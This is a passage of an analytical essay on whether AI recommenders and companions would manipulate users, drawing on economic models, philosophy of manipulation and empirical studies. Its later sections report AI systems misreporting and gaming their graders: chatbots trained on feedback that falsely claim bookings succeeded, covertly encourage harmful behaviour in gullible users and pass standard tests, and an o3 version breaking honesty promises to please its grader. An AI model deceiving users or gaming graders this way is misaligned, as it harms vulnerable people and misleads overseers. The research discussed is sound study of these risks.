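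The aligned system is also less helpful than it could be, because it doesn't account for whether the user will watch. Suppose video C is the bridge documentary with a small cliff-hanger added before each break, so that $\Delta_R^2$ is 0.06 and $\Delta_p^2$ is 0.25. She has a 73% chance of finishing it and gains 4 if she does, an average of 2.9 per recommendation, compared with 2.6 for video A. A system that maximized her average gain would recommend C, and it would have to know her weaknesses to do so. Whether that knowledge is dangerous depends on the system's goal.

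### Users who can leave

The simulated user returns every day, however much she loses. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) studied users who can stay away. They compare online content to a bowl of crisps at a party. A guest may eat all of them while hoping that the host won't refill the bowl.

In their model, an impulsive self and a thoughtful self share control of the user. Each item is worth $\bar{v}$ on average to the thoughtful self, and the time it takes is worth $W$. After each item, she still wants more with probability $q$. Once she has had enough, the impulsive self carries on anyway with probability $p$ per item, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the content's "moreishness". If she visits at all, her expected benefit $S$ and the expected number of items $T$ are

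$$S = \frac{\bar{v} - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p} \qquad\qquad T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The first term in each equation covers the items she wanted, and the second covers those she drifted into. Suppose $\bar{v}$ is 2, $W$ is 1 and $q$ is 0.8, so that she wants five items and gains 5 from them. If $p$ is 0.5, she consumes six items and gains 4. If $p$ is 0.8, she consumes nine and gains 1. At $p$ = 5/6 she consumes ten and gains nothing, and if the content is more moreish than that, she stops visiting.

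The platform gets the most viewing when the user's benefit reaches zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove this for any platform that can vary only the moreishness of its content. The option to leave protects the user from a loss like the −2.4 in the simulation, but it doesn't let her keep any of the benefit. A platform experimenting blindly might make its content too moreish and lose her, whereas one that knew her completely could stop just before the point where she would leave.

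Even this protection works only if she correctly predicts how much a visit will benefit her, including the impulsive items. If she underestimates how long she will stay, she will keep visiting even though the visits leave her worse off.

### Users who learn

*When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2024) models a platform whose users learn from experience. The platform offers one product at a time, and some poor products are "glossy", meaning they seem good for a while, like a mobile game that lets new players win early on. A user who buys a glossy product finds out that it is poor only after the gloss has worn off. The platform uses data from similar users to tell which products are glossy.

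If gloss wears off quickly, this knowledge makes users better off than they would be with a platform that lacked it. Selling them a glossy product would soon backfire, so the platform steers them towards better ones. If gloss lasts, it makes users worse off, because the platform can sell them poor products at high prices for a long time.

When gloss lasts and the products look about equally good at first, a platform that already has many products harms users more by adding others, since each new one may be glossy. Adding videos would have the opposite effect in Gorman and Armstrong's model. A video in that model can have both the right tricks and real value, whereas Acemoglu and colleagues assume that glossy products are always poor. An AI that can offer people anything might therefore serve them very well or very badly, depending on how often what attracts them is also good for them.

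The users in the model don't realise what the platform knows. This is important because if they did, they could treat any unexpected recommendation as a sign of manipulation, and the platform would be unable to use its knowledge at all. That is a real weakness in the scenario, though this defence requires people to stay suspicious of a companion they may regard as a friend.

A provider may also be able to stop people from learning their own tastes. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin, 2026) studies a consumer who discovers her tastes by trying things, often several at once. Suppose she expects a crime drama to be worth 6 to her and an interview to be worth 2, but each is really worth 4. If she watched only the drama, she would be disappointed and correct her mistake. If the provider always serves them together, she expects 8 and gets 8,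 so nothing surprises her and she goes on overrating crime dramas.

To design such a package, the provider has to know both her actual tastes and what she believes they are. This complicates Gorman and Armstrong's claim that knowledge of values is the safer kind, because here the provider needs to know her true values to keep her mistaken about them.

### Rival services

The simulated user has only one recommender. Competition might help her, but economists have found a case where it doesn't. That case is also an independent test of whether knowledge of weaknesses is worse than knowledge of preferences. *Naïveté-Based Discrimination* (Heidhues and Kőszegi, 2017) models a bank that charges a fee for the account and another for each dollar of overdraft. A minority of customers overdraw more than the rest, and the bank learns who they are.

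If these customers overdraw because they value the convenience, the bank removes their overdraft fee and charges them more for the account. They pay more overall, but they no longer avoid useful overdrafts, and the total benefit to the bank and its customers rises.

If customers overdraw by mistake, perhaps because they mistime their bills, they don't expect the fees and won't pay extra for the account. The bank can make more money from them only by making their mistakes more expensive. Suppose a quarter of customers are like this. If the bank can't tell who they are, it charges everyone 50 cents per dollar of overdraft, and each of these customers ends up $1 worse off than with no account. If it can tell, it charges them $2 per dollar, each ends up $4 worse off, and the total benefit falls.

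A rival bank can't attract these customers with a lower overdraft fee, because they don't expect to pay one. Banks compete on the account fee instead, and the overdraft fee doesn't change. This supports Akerlof and Shiller's view that a market with many sellers can keep exploiting people's weaknesses.

Knowledge of customers' weaknesses is often worse than knowledge of their preferences, but Heidhues and Kőszegi also describe markets where it does no overall harm. Some mobile phone customers waste effort rationing their calls to avoid extra charges. A company that could identify them perfectly would drop those charges for them, which would maximize the total benefit, though careless customers would still pay. When car dealers sell useless extras such as paint protection, knowing who is gullible changes nothing, because dealers offer the extras to everyone and only the gullible accept.

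### Goals and knowledge

In Gorman and Armstrong's simulation, the largest lasting difference comes from the goal. The all-knowing recommender and the aligned one both know their users' preferences and choose from the same videos for the same users, but the all-knowing one leaves users at −2.4 and the aligned one leaves them at +3. The four systems that aim for full views start with very different knowledge and reach the same result. The simulation is at least as good an argument about what AI should aim for as about what AI should know, though it is usually used for the latter.

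Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, tested how a recommender's goal affects real people. They asked 898 participants how much they actually wanted to read various news articles, and how much they would ideally want to. They used the answers to build two recommenders from the same kind of data, one to predict actual preferences and the other to predict ideal ones. They then recommended an article to each of 6,488 new participants, choosing it at random for some of them as a comparison.

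Where the two recommenders disagreed, 52% of people chose to read the article that matched their actual preferences, and 40% chose the one that matched their ideals. People also enjoyed the "actual" articles more. But everyone had to read the recommended article in the end, and those who read an "ideal" one gave it a higher rating for making them better off (3.91 versus 3.20 on a seven-point scale). This resembles the simulation, where the aligned system gets fewer views and does users more good. The harm was milder than in the simulation, though, since even the recommender that targeted actual preferences beat random choice on every measure, including how much better off people felt.

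Social media provides evidence on a larger scale. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared what Twitter's algorithm showed 806 users in February 2023 with the latest tweets from accounts they followed. The algorithm, which predicted what users would engage with, showed them angrier tweets and more hostility towards political opponents, and they did not prefer the political tweets it selected. Ranking the same tweets by what users said they wanted to see reduced the anger and hostility, but may have shown them more tweets they already agreed with.

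Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, found a similar gap after Twitter became X. Among 715 American users, posts from the accounts they followed tended to express the users' own values, with an average correlation of 0.30. The algorithm's promotion of those posts was slightly negatively correlated with the users' values, at −0.15. A second study found the same gap for Democrats but a very small positive correlation for Republicans.

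Epstein and colleagues suspect, but have not shown, that replies are part of the reason. People often reply to posts they object to, and X's algorithm may give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If they are right, the algorithm exploited a human weakness without a list of such weaknesses, because its goal rewarded these replies and it had plenty of data about who replies.

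A company would have some reason to target users' ideals instead. Khambatta's participants were willing to pay more for the recommender that did this, and were more likely to say they would use it again. But the difference in how likely they were to use it again was only 0.18 points on a seven-point scale, and a company that earns its money from clicks would have to weigh that gain against losing nearly a quarter of them.

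## When would influence by such a system count as manipulation?

A superintelligent machine could surely influence people, but if manipulation requires an intention, it remains an open question whether a machine can manipulate anyone. Most people would say that Gorman and Armstrong's recommender manipulates its users when it picks a video for its cliff-hangers, yet it only maximises a score, and it is hard to believe that it intends anything by its choices. Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson discuss this problem in "Manipulative Machines", a chapter in Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*.

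Two people can agree on everything the Omniscience AI would do and still disagree about whether it would manipulate its users, because they define manipulation differently. The definition also affects what engineers try to prevent. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, points out that designers who think of manipulation as hidden influence will look for quite different things from designers who think of it as social pressure.

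### Hidden influence, trickery and pressure

*The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) sorts most accounts of manipulation into three groups, which treat it as bypassing a person's reasoning, as trickery, or as pressure.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum hold a well-known version of the view that manipulation bypasses reasoning. They define it as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. Influence is hidden when people aren't conscious of it and couldn't easily become conscious of it. The companion that waits for a lonely evening to offer a subscription fits this definition. The customer sees the offer but doesn't know why it came that night.

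Plenty of manipulation happens in the open, though. A teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing. House buyers may know why the estate agent has filled the kitchen with the smell of fresh cookies and still be swayed by it. Klenk also objects on moral grounds that if manipulation has to be hidden, exposing it ends it, so it becomes the victims' job to stay alert rather than the manipulator's job to stop.

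The definition can also be too broad. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal "without their full awareness or understanding". No human can understand the Omniscience AI's model of society, so no customer fully understands why it says what it says. By that standard, almost anything it told a customer in order to make a sale, even the price, would be manipulation.

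Philosophers who think of manipulation as trickery start from the idea that mental states can be faulty in different ways. A belief can be false, an emotion can be out of proportion, and a person can pay too much attention to something that hardly matters. Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that a manipulator tries to cause such faults. A companion that kept mentioning a rival's single breakdown would be doing this even if the breakdown was real.

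Pressure can work without trickery. If a companion turns cold whenever its user mentions a rival, she may give in just to restore the mood, with no false beliefs about what is going on. In a 2025 book, Noggle tries to cover both trickery and pressure by defining manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. On this account, someone who gives in to pressure makes the mistake of acting against her own better judgement. This is very close to what *irrationality* means in Hibbard's argument, so if Noggle is right, a system that exploits people's irrationality manipulates them almost by definition. But it is doubtful that everyone who gives in to pressure is making a mistake, since keeping the peace with a companion one talks to every day may be worth the price of a subscription.

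Shlomo Cohen, also in a 2025 book, argues that manipulation can't be strictly defined. Cases of it resemble each other to different degrees, and the metaphor of operating a person like a machine unites them. Typical features include getting inside someone's head, exploiting psychological vulnerabilities and lacking transparency. The Omniscience AI has all of these. But Cohen thinks manipulation isn't typically bad, because people constantly use mild forms of it to put each other at ease. On his view, an AI that manipulated people would not necessarily be doing anything wrong.

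### Does a manipulator need an intention?

Marcia Baron argues that manipulators aim to get someone to do something and are reckless about how they achieve it, though they may not be aware of this aim. Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who sends extravagant presents to relatives she thinks are neglecting her. The presents are an attempt to make them feel guilty, but Joan doesn't consciously intend this. Both accounts still require a motive, even if it is unconscious, and it is unclear whether a machine has motives of any kind.

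Other philosophers, including Anne Barnhill and Allen Wood, focus instead on the kind of influence. Barnhill defines manipulation as directly influencing someone's beliefs, desires or emotions so that they fall short of the ideals for such states, in ways that are probably not in that person's interest. A machine can do that whether or not it has a mind.

People often influence each other in ways that bypass reasoning, without manipulating anyone. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, a short public version of Pepp and colleagues' chapter, describes a man called Daniel who, because of another person, suddenly feels a strong desire to get drunk and relive the early excitement of a past relationship. The influence bypasses his reasoning and may well be bad for him, but the other person hasn't manipulated him.

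Pepp and colleagues think the intention-free view can be repaired by also requiring that the behaviour occur partly because it tends to have that kind of influence. This rules out Daniel's case, since the person who set off his desire wasn't there because of that effect. The added condition doesn't require a mind. Some butterflies have wing spots that look like eyes because such spots frighten birds, even though no butterfly planned them.

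The Omniscience AI clearly meets this condition. It makes the offer on a lonely evening because offers on lonely evenings tend to succeed.

The condition also covers systems that learn by trial and error. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) imagine a system that does something covert and harmful while trying out actions, and say it seems to have done so "accidentally". If the system repeats the action because it worked, the repetition is not accidental. In Klenk's similar example, a website owner runs an automated test of several page designs, and the software keeps whichever one sells most. That design may make it very hard to cancel, even though nobody intended to trap customers. By Pepp and colleagues' standard, the page is manipulative because the software kept it for its effect.

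One can also deal with the missing intention by saying that only beings with intentions manipulate in the full sense, and that machines do so in a looser sense. Another option is to rely on somebody else's intention. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists the designers, the user, and the purpose or foreseeable effects of the product as possible sources. The makers of the companion app Replika describe it as offering an "actual emotional connection", which is good evidence of what they want it to do. The chief executive of Omniscience wanted only profit, so the argument there has to rely on what the company could have foreseen. That may be enough to hold the company responsible, but we learn less from it about what the AI itself is doing.

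Researchers who test current models still define manipulation by intention to some extent. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines it as influencing people's decisions by "deliberately circumventing or depreciating their capacity to reason". Whether a language model's influence fits this definition depends heavily on what "deliberately" means for a language model.

### Indifference and effects

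On Klenk's own account, manipulation is influence that aims to be effective but isn't explained by an aim to reveal reasons to the other person. It doesn't require an intention to deceive or harm. A fraudster who pretends to be somebody's child in trouble, for example, lies only to get the money, and would use any other method that worked. Klenk thinks the account can also be applied to a machine, by asking what function a message has. A video service's "watch next" button is manipulative if its function is to keep people watching rather than to help them decide what is worth watching.

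By Klenk's standard, even a plain offer that the Omniscience AI makes at an ordinary time of day is manipulation. The AI's only goal is profit, so nothing it says is explained by an aim to reveal reasons. It makes the plain offer only because the timed offer is too risky.

That seems too strong. In one of his own examples, Klenk agrees with Noggle that dressing up for a job interview doesn't look like manipulation. But people dress up to make an impression, and a new suit reveals very little about how well someone will do the job. If indifference to reasons were enough for manipulation, wearing the suit would be manipulative. Klenk's account is more convincing as a description of what is worrying about the AI's general policy than as a test of whether each thing it says is manipulative.

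*Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (Tarsney, 2024) proposes judging an AI's statements only by their effects. A statement is manipulative if it leads people away from the choices they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, in which they have all the relevant information and enough time to think. Tarsney wants researchers to be able to create these conditions, so that they could determine by experiment whether a statement is manipulative without first agreeing on what is good for people.

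Tarsney asks what people would endorse rather than what is best for them because a system that steered people towards what was objectively best could exaggerate the benefits of exercise or hide evidence about a vaccine's side effects. He thinks we shouldn't accept this from AI, at least for the foreseeable future, because the system would in practice be promoting the values of its developers or regulators.

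His test is stricter than ordinary standards of honesty. People tolerate salespeople who mention their car's safety award and leave out a rival's better one, partly because they know the trick and partly because salespeople aren't much cleverer than their customers. A far more capable system could do much more damage by carefully selecting which truths to tell.

The test is more lenient than the definitions above in one respect, though. Suppose a lonely customer buys the subscription at midnight, but would also have chosen it when well rested and fully informed. By Tarsney's standard, the companion hasn't manipulated her, because it hasn't led her away from the choice she would have made under those better conditions. Many people would say that it did manipulate her, and that she was lucky the subscription suited her.

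### Four questions and three cases

Carroll and colleagues don't choose a single definition. They describe four features, or axes, that different definitions combine in different ways:

- **Incentives.** A system has an incentive to influence people if changing their behaviour, beliefs, preferences or state of mind would increase its reward in training. It may have an incentive and never act on it.
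- **Intent.** A system intends to do something if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects an objective. This implies nothing about consciousness.
- **Covertness.** This is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- **Harm.** The usual test is whether the person would have been better off without the system's action.

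Carroll and colleagues discuss a definition from Ashton under which a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe the result when it occurs, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. The Omniscience AI intends the sale by this definition, because it could have made a plain offer, it will observe the customer saying yes, its environment model predicts that she will, and the sale raises its utility. It is less clear that it intends to exploit her loneliness, because its model may contain nothing that corresponds to loneliness. Carroll and colleagues warn that a system's planning may not look like planning to influence someone's mind, even if that is the result.

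Three cases show that the axes can vary independently. In the first, an AI companion gets users to love it because people who love their companions spend more. In the second, a customer is about to cancel, and the companion waits until she has had a bad day to tell her, truthfully, how often she has used it that month. In the third, the companion hides the "next episode" button after midnight because people who sleep well are more likely to renew.

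| Case | Incentive | Intent | Covertness | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making itself loved | Yes | Yes | She notices the warmth but not its purpose | Anything from none to severe |
| True, well-timed argument | Yes | Yes | The argument is open and the timing is hidden | Depends on whether she should have cancelled |
| Helpful nudge | Yes | Yes | Hidden, unless she asked for it | None, apart from a possible loss of autonomy |

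The system has an incentive and an intention in all three cases, so only covertness and harm can separate them.

The most serious case is the companion that makes itself loved, because it appears to care about its user while its warmth is there to make her spend. The philosopher Sarah Buss argues that people winning someone's love often manipulate each other in harmless or even valuable ways, but both people in a romance usually want roughly what they appear to want. If the company told the user plainly what the warmth was for and she still enjoyed it, it would be more like a good waiter's friendliness. Patricia Greenspan's suggestion that wrongful manipulation violates the terms of a relationship explains the difference well.

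In the second case, everything the companion tells the customer is true and relevant, but she can't see that it saved the information for a day when she would be too tired to think about her budget. Carroll and colleagues give a simpler example of how truth can mislead, in which someone who doesn't want you to board a plane tells you about real recent crashes. The companion's argument is manipulative if it works because she is tired. If it would have worked just as well when she was rested, it is hard to see what she could complain about.

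The nudge resembles the well-known case of organ donation, where far more people are registered as donors when they have to opt out than when they have to opt in. Some defenders of nudges argue that they can't be manipulative because every screen has to have some layout. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds that passengers on a crowded train can't avoid bumping into each other, but this doesn't entitle a man on his way to a job interview to bump a rival out of the door.

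Consent is a better defence of the nudge. Carroll and colleagues argue that people can meaningfully agree to influence, for example by asking a recommender to get them to learn more mathematics. A user who asks her companion on Sunday to make it hard for her to stay up on Monday is using it as a tool. If she never asked, the companion has influenced her in a way she might have refused, even if she sleeps better for it. That is a small wrong at most, and calling both this and the first case manipulation makes the word less useful.

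### The one true reason that will move you

An all-knowing system raises a harder version of the second case. Suppose a user wants to cancel her AI companion because she can't afford it. The companion has forty true facts that bear on her decision, and it correctly predicts that only one will change her mind. Last spring, it reminded her to book a scan that found a tumour early. It mentions the scan, and she decides not to cancel. The companion did not exploit timing, since mentioning the scan would have worked on any day.

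The case for calling this persuasion is strong. The scan happened, it is a good reason to keep the companion, and she can think it over and reject it. A friend might have said the same thing. Good teachers also choose reasons to suit the listener. A teacher who knows which step of a proof a pupil has missed can explain that step and be certain the pupil will accept the conclusion, and nobody would call that manipulation.

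Some people would object that an argument she was bound to accept left her no choice. Philosophers sometimes say that influence is acceptable only if people can resist it without too much effort. But *Rational Persuasion, Effort and 'Easy Resistibility'* points out that this standard would rule out some ordinary rational persuasion, since a really good argument can be very hard to resist.

The feeling that certainty rules out choice may also come from how we think about people. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* traces everyday ideas of agency and manipulation to a sense that people are intrinsically unpredictable, which doesn't correspond to anything real. A system with full knowledge would predict a user's response to every argument, including the fairest possible summary of both sides, so its certainty can't distinguish manipulative arguments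 from others.

Gorin (2014) makes the best case on the other side in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, arguing that people can manipulate others using only good reasons and sound arguments. In one of his examples, James will inherit money when his cousin Jacques dies. Jacques believes that without God life would be meaningless and he would have no reason to live. James finds the most powerful arguments against God's existence and presents them to Jacques, who thinks them through calmly, accepts them and kills himself. Gorin counts this as manipulation even though James exploited no bias and did nothing to impair his cousin's reasoning.

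Someone could reply that James took advantage of Jacques's mistaken view of what makes life worth living. Gorin has another example that avoids this objection, because nothing is wrong with the reasons. A man plans to tell a friend an enormous lie in two months, and until then he gives her sensible advice and sound arguments to earn her trust. But he has to leave the country and never tells the lie. Gorin says that if she later read his diary, she could reasonably conclude that he had been manipulating her for the whole two months.

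Gorin builds on Claudia Mills's idea that "for the manipulator, reasons are tools". Mills thought that manipulators pass off bad reasons as good ones. Gorin replies that a person who cares only about what works will use a good reason whenever it works better. The Omniscience AI uses reasons this way. It mentioned the scan because that would keep the subscription going, and it would have said something misleading if that had been more profitable.

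The companion also didn't mention that a free calendar app would have sent the same reminder, though it knew this. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, argues that silence of this kind can turn a sound argument into manipulation. In Breakey's cases, the persuader sincerely believes the conclusion but deliberately withholds a fact that the listener might count against it, and the listener has no strong reason to expect this. If this wrongs the listener even when the persuader is sincere, a system that doesn't care whether the conclusion is true can hardly be more justified in doing it.

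Breakey allows several excuses. Emphasising one's best points isn't manipulation, and a speaker with little time may have to leave things out. But in a long discussion, or a series of them, the speaker eventually has time to mention the awkward fact, and a companion that talks to its user every day soon has that time. Salespeople also have an excuse, because everyone expects them to be one-sided. The companion is a salesperson that its user may regard as a friend, and Breakey warns that manipulation can easily occur when people have conflicting expectations of someone's role.

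He also suggests a "sunlight test", which a method passes if it would still work once the other person understood it. The companion could say, "Of the forty things I might have told you, I picked the scan because I predicted it would make you stay." She might still think the scan was a good reason to stay. If the companion added, "and I didn't mention that a free app would have reminded you too", she would probably cancel. The omission fails the test, but the choice of argument may pass.

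In most real cases, whether the influence is manipulative will depend on omissions like this one. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) gives the selective use of facts as a case where there may be no clear line between rational and manipulative persuasion. But if the user would change her mind on hearing what the system left out, the system manipulated her, even if its argument was true.

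If the companion had told her about the free app and she had stayed anyway, the only reason to call this manipulation would be its motive for choosing its argument. She would have lost nothing in that conversation. But the companion would have been honest only because honesty served its purpose, so she would have no reason to expect honesty next time. Gorin's argument is therefore a better guide to whether she should trust the companion than to whether it wronged her that time.

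Even if each conversation is fair, their combined effect could be worrying. According to *Sophistry on steroids?* (2025), the main danger of persuasive AI is that a few powerful actors may come to dominate the "marketplace of arguments", the stock of arguments people use to discuss moral and political issues. The Omniscience AI talks to everyone, so it could give each voter one sound argument against regulating AI, chosen to suit that voter. It might not manipulate any of them, but a single company would still have decided which arguments the whole country heard.

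## Would such a system have a reason to manipulate?

Knowing how to manipulate people does not give an AI a reason to do it, so even an AI that could choose which arguments a whole country heard might have no motive to use that ability.

Hibbard accepts that knowing people's weaknesses doesn't by itself give an AI a reason to exploit them. His AI would lie and manipulate only to increase its utility, so it would have no reason to do so if its utility didn't depend on what people do. The disagreement is about how many goals would give an AI a reason to manipulate people. If only a few would, the chief executive of Omniscience picked a bad instruction, and a more careful company could pick a better one. If most of the goals that anyone would give a powerful AI would do so, the scenario is close to what we should expect by default.

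### Paths through the user

Researchers can check whether a particular goal gives a system a reason to manipulate by drawing a *causal influence diagram*. The points in the diagram represent the system's decisions, the relevant facts about the world, and the system's utility, and the arrows run from causes to effects. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a recommender that shows posts to a user, using a diagram adapted from Evans and Kasirzadeh.

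On Monday the user is in a certain state, which includes her mood, opinions and habits. The recommender observes this state and picks a post. Her state and the post together determine Monday's reward, which might be 1 if she clicks and 0 if she doesn't. They also affect her state on Tuesday, since the post may leave her angrier or more curious than she was. Tuesday's state and Tuesday's post then determine Tuesday's reward. If $a_1$ is Monday's post, $s_2$ is her state on Tuesday and $r_2$ is Tuesday's reward, the diagram contains this path:

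$$a_1 \to s_2 \to r_2$$

A system has an incentive to influence something if a path runs from its action, through that thing, to its utility. A recommender that tries to maximise its total reward over both days therefore has an incentive to influence what the user is like on Tuesday. If its utility included only Monday's reward, and not $r_2$, this path would give it no incentive.

A system can exploit people without having an incentive to change them. The recommender in Gorman and Armstrong's simulation exploited weaknesses its user already had, and the ten numbers representing her never changed. Removing the incentive to change people would not stop a system from exploiting them this way.

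The same method works for other goals. Suppose an AI is scored on how well its forecasts match the next day's weather. Changing people's beliefs wouldn't improve its score, because rain doesn't depend on what anybody believes about it. But if an AI forecasts a petrol shortage, drivers will rush to fill their tanks, which may cause the shortage and make the forecast correct.

An AI's incentive to manipulate also depends on who scores its work. If a human reader scores its mathematical proofs, the AI can gain by writing arguments that merely look right, which wouldn't help if a computer program checked them. Many of the jobs people want AI to do, such as giving advice, teaching and keeping someone company, are hard to score without relying on people's reactions, so there is good reason to expect incentives to influence people to be common.

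A powerful system may also have a reason to manipulate people when its goal has nothing to do with them. Hibbard imagines a machine that aims only to play chess as well as possible. It might take apart our infrastructure to build itself more circuits, or destroy a rival machine that could beat it. Since people own the computers and can turn the machine off, persuading them to help would be another way to win more games. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the abilities of advanced models. Its *Incident Report* describes a 2026 test, run with some safeguards off, in which an agent tried to deceive a real person to complete its task, though nobody had asked it to deceive anyone.

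But manipulation isn't necessarily the best option, even when it would help. The chess machine may improve more by practising than by manipulating its owners, who might become suspicious and unplug it. Although it is fairly easy to argue that manipulating people could help a powerful AI achieve most goals, it is much harder to argue that manipulation will usually beat the alternatives.

### Cheap influence and long horizons

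Whether such a system has a reason to manipulate depends partly on how far ahead it plans and how much effort it takes to change someone. Suppose a recommender shows its user ten posts a day. When she is calm, she clicks on six of ten balanced posts but four of ten angry ones. After a week of only angry posts, she is angry enough to click on eight of ten.

Suppose that making a user angry reduces her clicks by two a day for the first week and increases them by two a day after that. The recommender breaks even after two weeks, so it will show her balanced posts if it plans only a week ahead, but will spend the first week making her angry if it plans a month ahead.

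Now suppose the recommender knows her well enough to make her angry in two days. It loses only four clicks and breaks even on the fourth day, so even the system that plans a week ahead will do it. Its goal is still to get clicks, but it now has a reason to manipulate her.

The objection that knowledge isn't a motive is correct. The best reply is that knowledge can make influence easy enough for an existing motive to lead to manipulation. Carroll and colleagues argue more generally that a system that can easily influence people will often have an incentive to do so, because its reward will usually depend in some way on what people do. A system that hardly affects people probably won't have this incentive. They add that a longer horizon gives a system more opportunities, since a recommender can't get someone addicted in a single step.

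### From incentive to action

The agent in Hibbard's equations acts on an incentive whenever doing so serves its objective, but real systems often don't. Carroll and colleagues list several reasons: a system may have too little data, training or capacity, or it may settle on a strategy that is better than similar ones but not the best overall.

For example, if the recommender learned by trial and error, it might try angry posts for a day or two, get four clicks instead of six, and go back to balanced posts before it could learn that her clicks rise after a week. A system with a good environment model could predict the rise without trying angry posts. This is one reason to expect an AI like Omniscience's to act on incentives that simpler systems miss.

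Systems can also manipulate people without an incentive to do so. Language models learn from text written by people, which contains plenty of manipulation, and they may imitate it. This should be less worrying than the kind of manipulation Hibbard describes, because nothing would select the tricks that work best on a particular person.

Whether training finds the tricks that work is a question for experiments, and the results so far are worrying.

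### Training on users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots to please their users and examined what the chatbots learned. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already had safety training. It talked to simulated users, played by other language models, whose reactions served as a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Williams and colleagues retrained the model on this feedback, then repeated both steps with new conversations until user satisfaction stopped rising.

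In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error the users couldn't see. Users tended to give negative feedback if the chatbot mentioned the error. The chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, or to discourage them from taking the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather.

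In other settings, the model learned to encourage people tempted by drugs, theft or violence, and to agree with users' political views, however extreme. When users were unsure whether to try something harmful such as smoking, it learned to leave out the dangers. The original model had behaved well in almost all of these conversations, except some about trying something harmful. The new behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then got worse.

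At first, all the simulated users rewarded this kind of behaviour, which is unrealistic, since many people with a drug problem would rather hear a difficult truth. Williams and colleagues therefore reran the setting about temptations with two groups of users, one whose profiles implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and one whose profiles implied that they were independent. Only the gullible group rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when just 2% of users were in that group, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could do this even without any mention of gullibility in their profiles.

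This closely resembles the subscription example, in which a system that could tell customers apart exploited only those unlikely to notice. Here, the chatbot learned the strategy in training because it earned the most approval, without anyone calculating that it would work. The chatbot was also hard to catch. The version that targeted 2% of users scored the same as the original model on standard tests for toxic language and for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

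Knowledge about users makes this targeting possible. AI companies usually train their models on ratings from paid workers, and the model generally knows nothing about the person who will rate its answer. Williams and colleagues point out that such a model can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. A companion AI that remembers its users can learn which tricks work on each of them.

In the booking setting, using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the chatbot from lying about the booking, but it learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect. Users still disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot still had an incentive to manipulate them to get their approval.

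When Williams and colleagues let the chatbot reason privately before answering, it almost always justified its harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. This reasoning may not reveal what produces a model's answers, so it is weak evidence of what the chatbot was trying to do. But it does show that a chatbot can learn to manipulate people without any sign of ill will in its reasoning, much as in Hibbard's story.

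The experiment's main weakness is that its users were simulated, and the researchers decided what they would reward. In the setting about trying something harmful, for instance, users who took the bad advice had a good experience and then tended to rate the chatbot more highly. Williams and colleagues accept that this is unrealistic. The experiment is strong evidence that training can find a way to exploit people's weaknesses if one exists, but it doesn't measure how many real users could be exploited this way.

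They reply that a very small number would be enough. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues, in which models learned to mislead human evaluators about whether answers were correct. This deception is milder than encouraging drug use, but it involved real people.

The experiment does not support the claim about long horizons. Williams and colleagues tried training with horizons of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with one or two. They attribute this to unstable training and still expect better methods to produce more effective manipulation. They may be right, but so far the argument about long horizons is mostly theoretical.

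### Seeking the grader's approval

A company could avoid some of these problems by not training on its users' approval. AI companies already do much of their training with automatic graders, such as programs that check whether code works. In *reinforcement learning*, the grader scores what the model does, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. This can teach the model to aim for high scores instead of doing what its developers intended. Researchers call this *reward-seeking*.

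Reward-seeking is difficult to detect because a reward-seeker and a model with the intended goal behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) told them apart by changing what models believed about their graders. They took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences.

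The same information could have gone in the model's instructions, but the model might not have believed it, or might have realised it was being tested. Each copy then got a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded finishing | Believed the grader rewarded honesty |
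|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Whether the late version was honest depended largely on what it thought the grader wanted. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend when the preferences concerned trivial points of coding style, such as whether to use double quotes. As training went on, the model increasingly followed the grader's preferences when they conflicted with those of users or developers. Its behaviour changed much less when the conflict was between two other parties.

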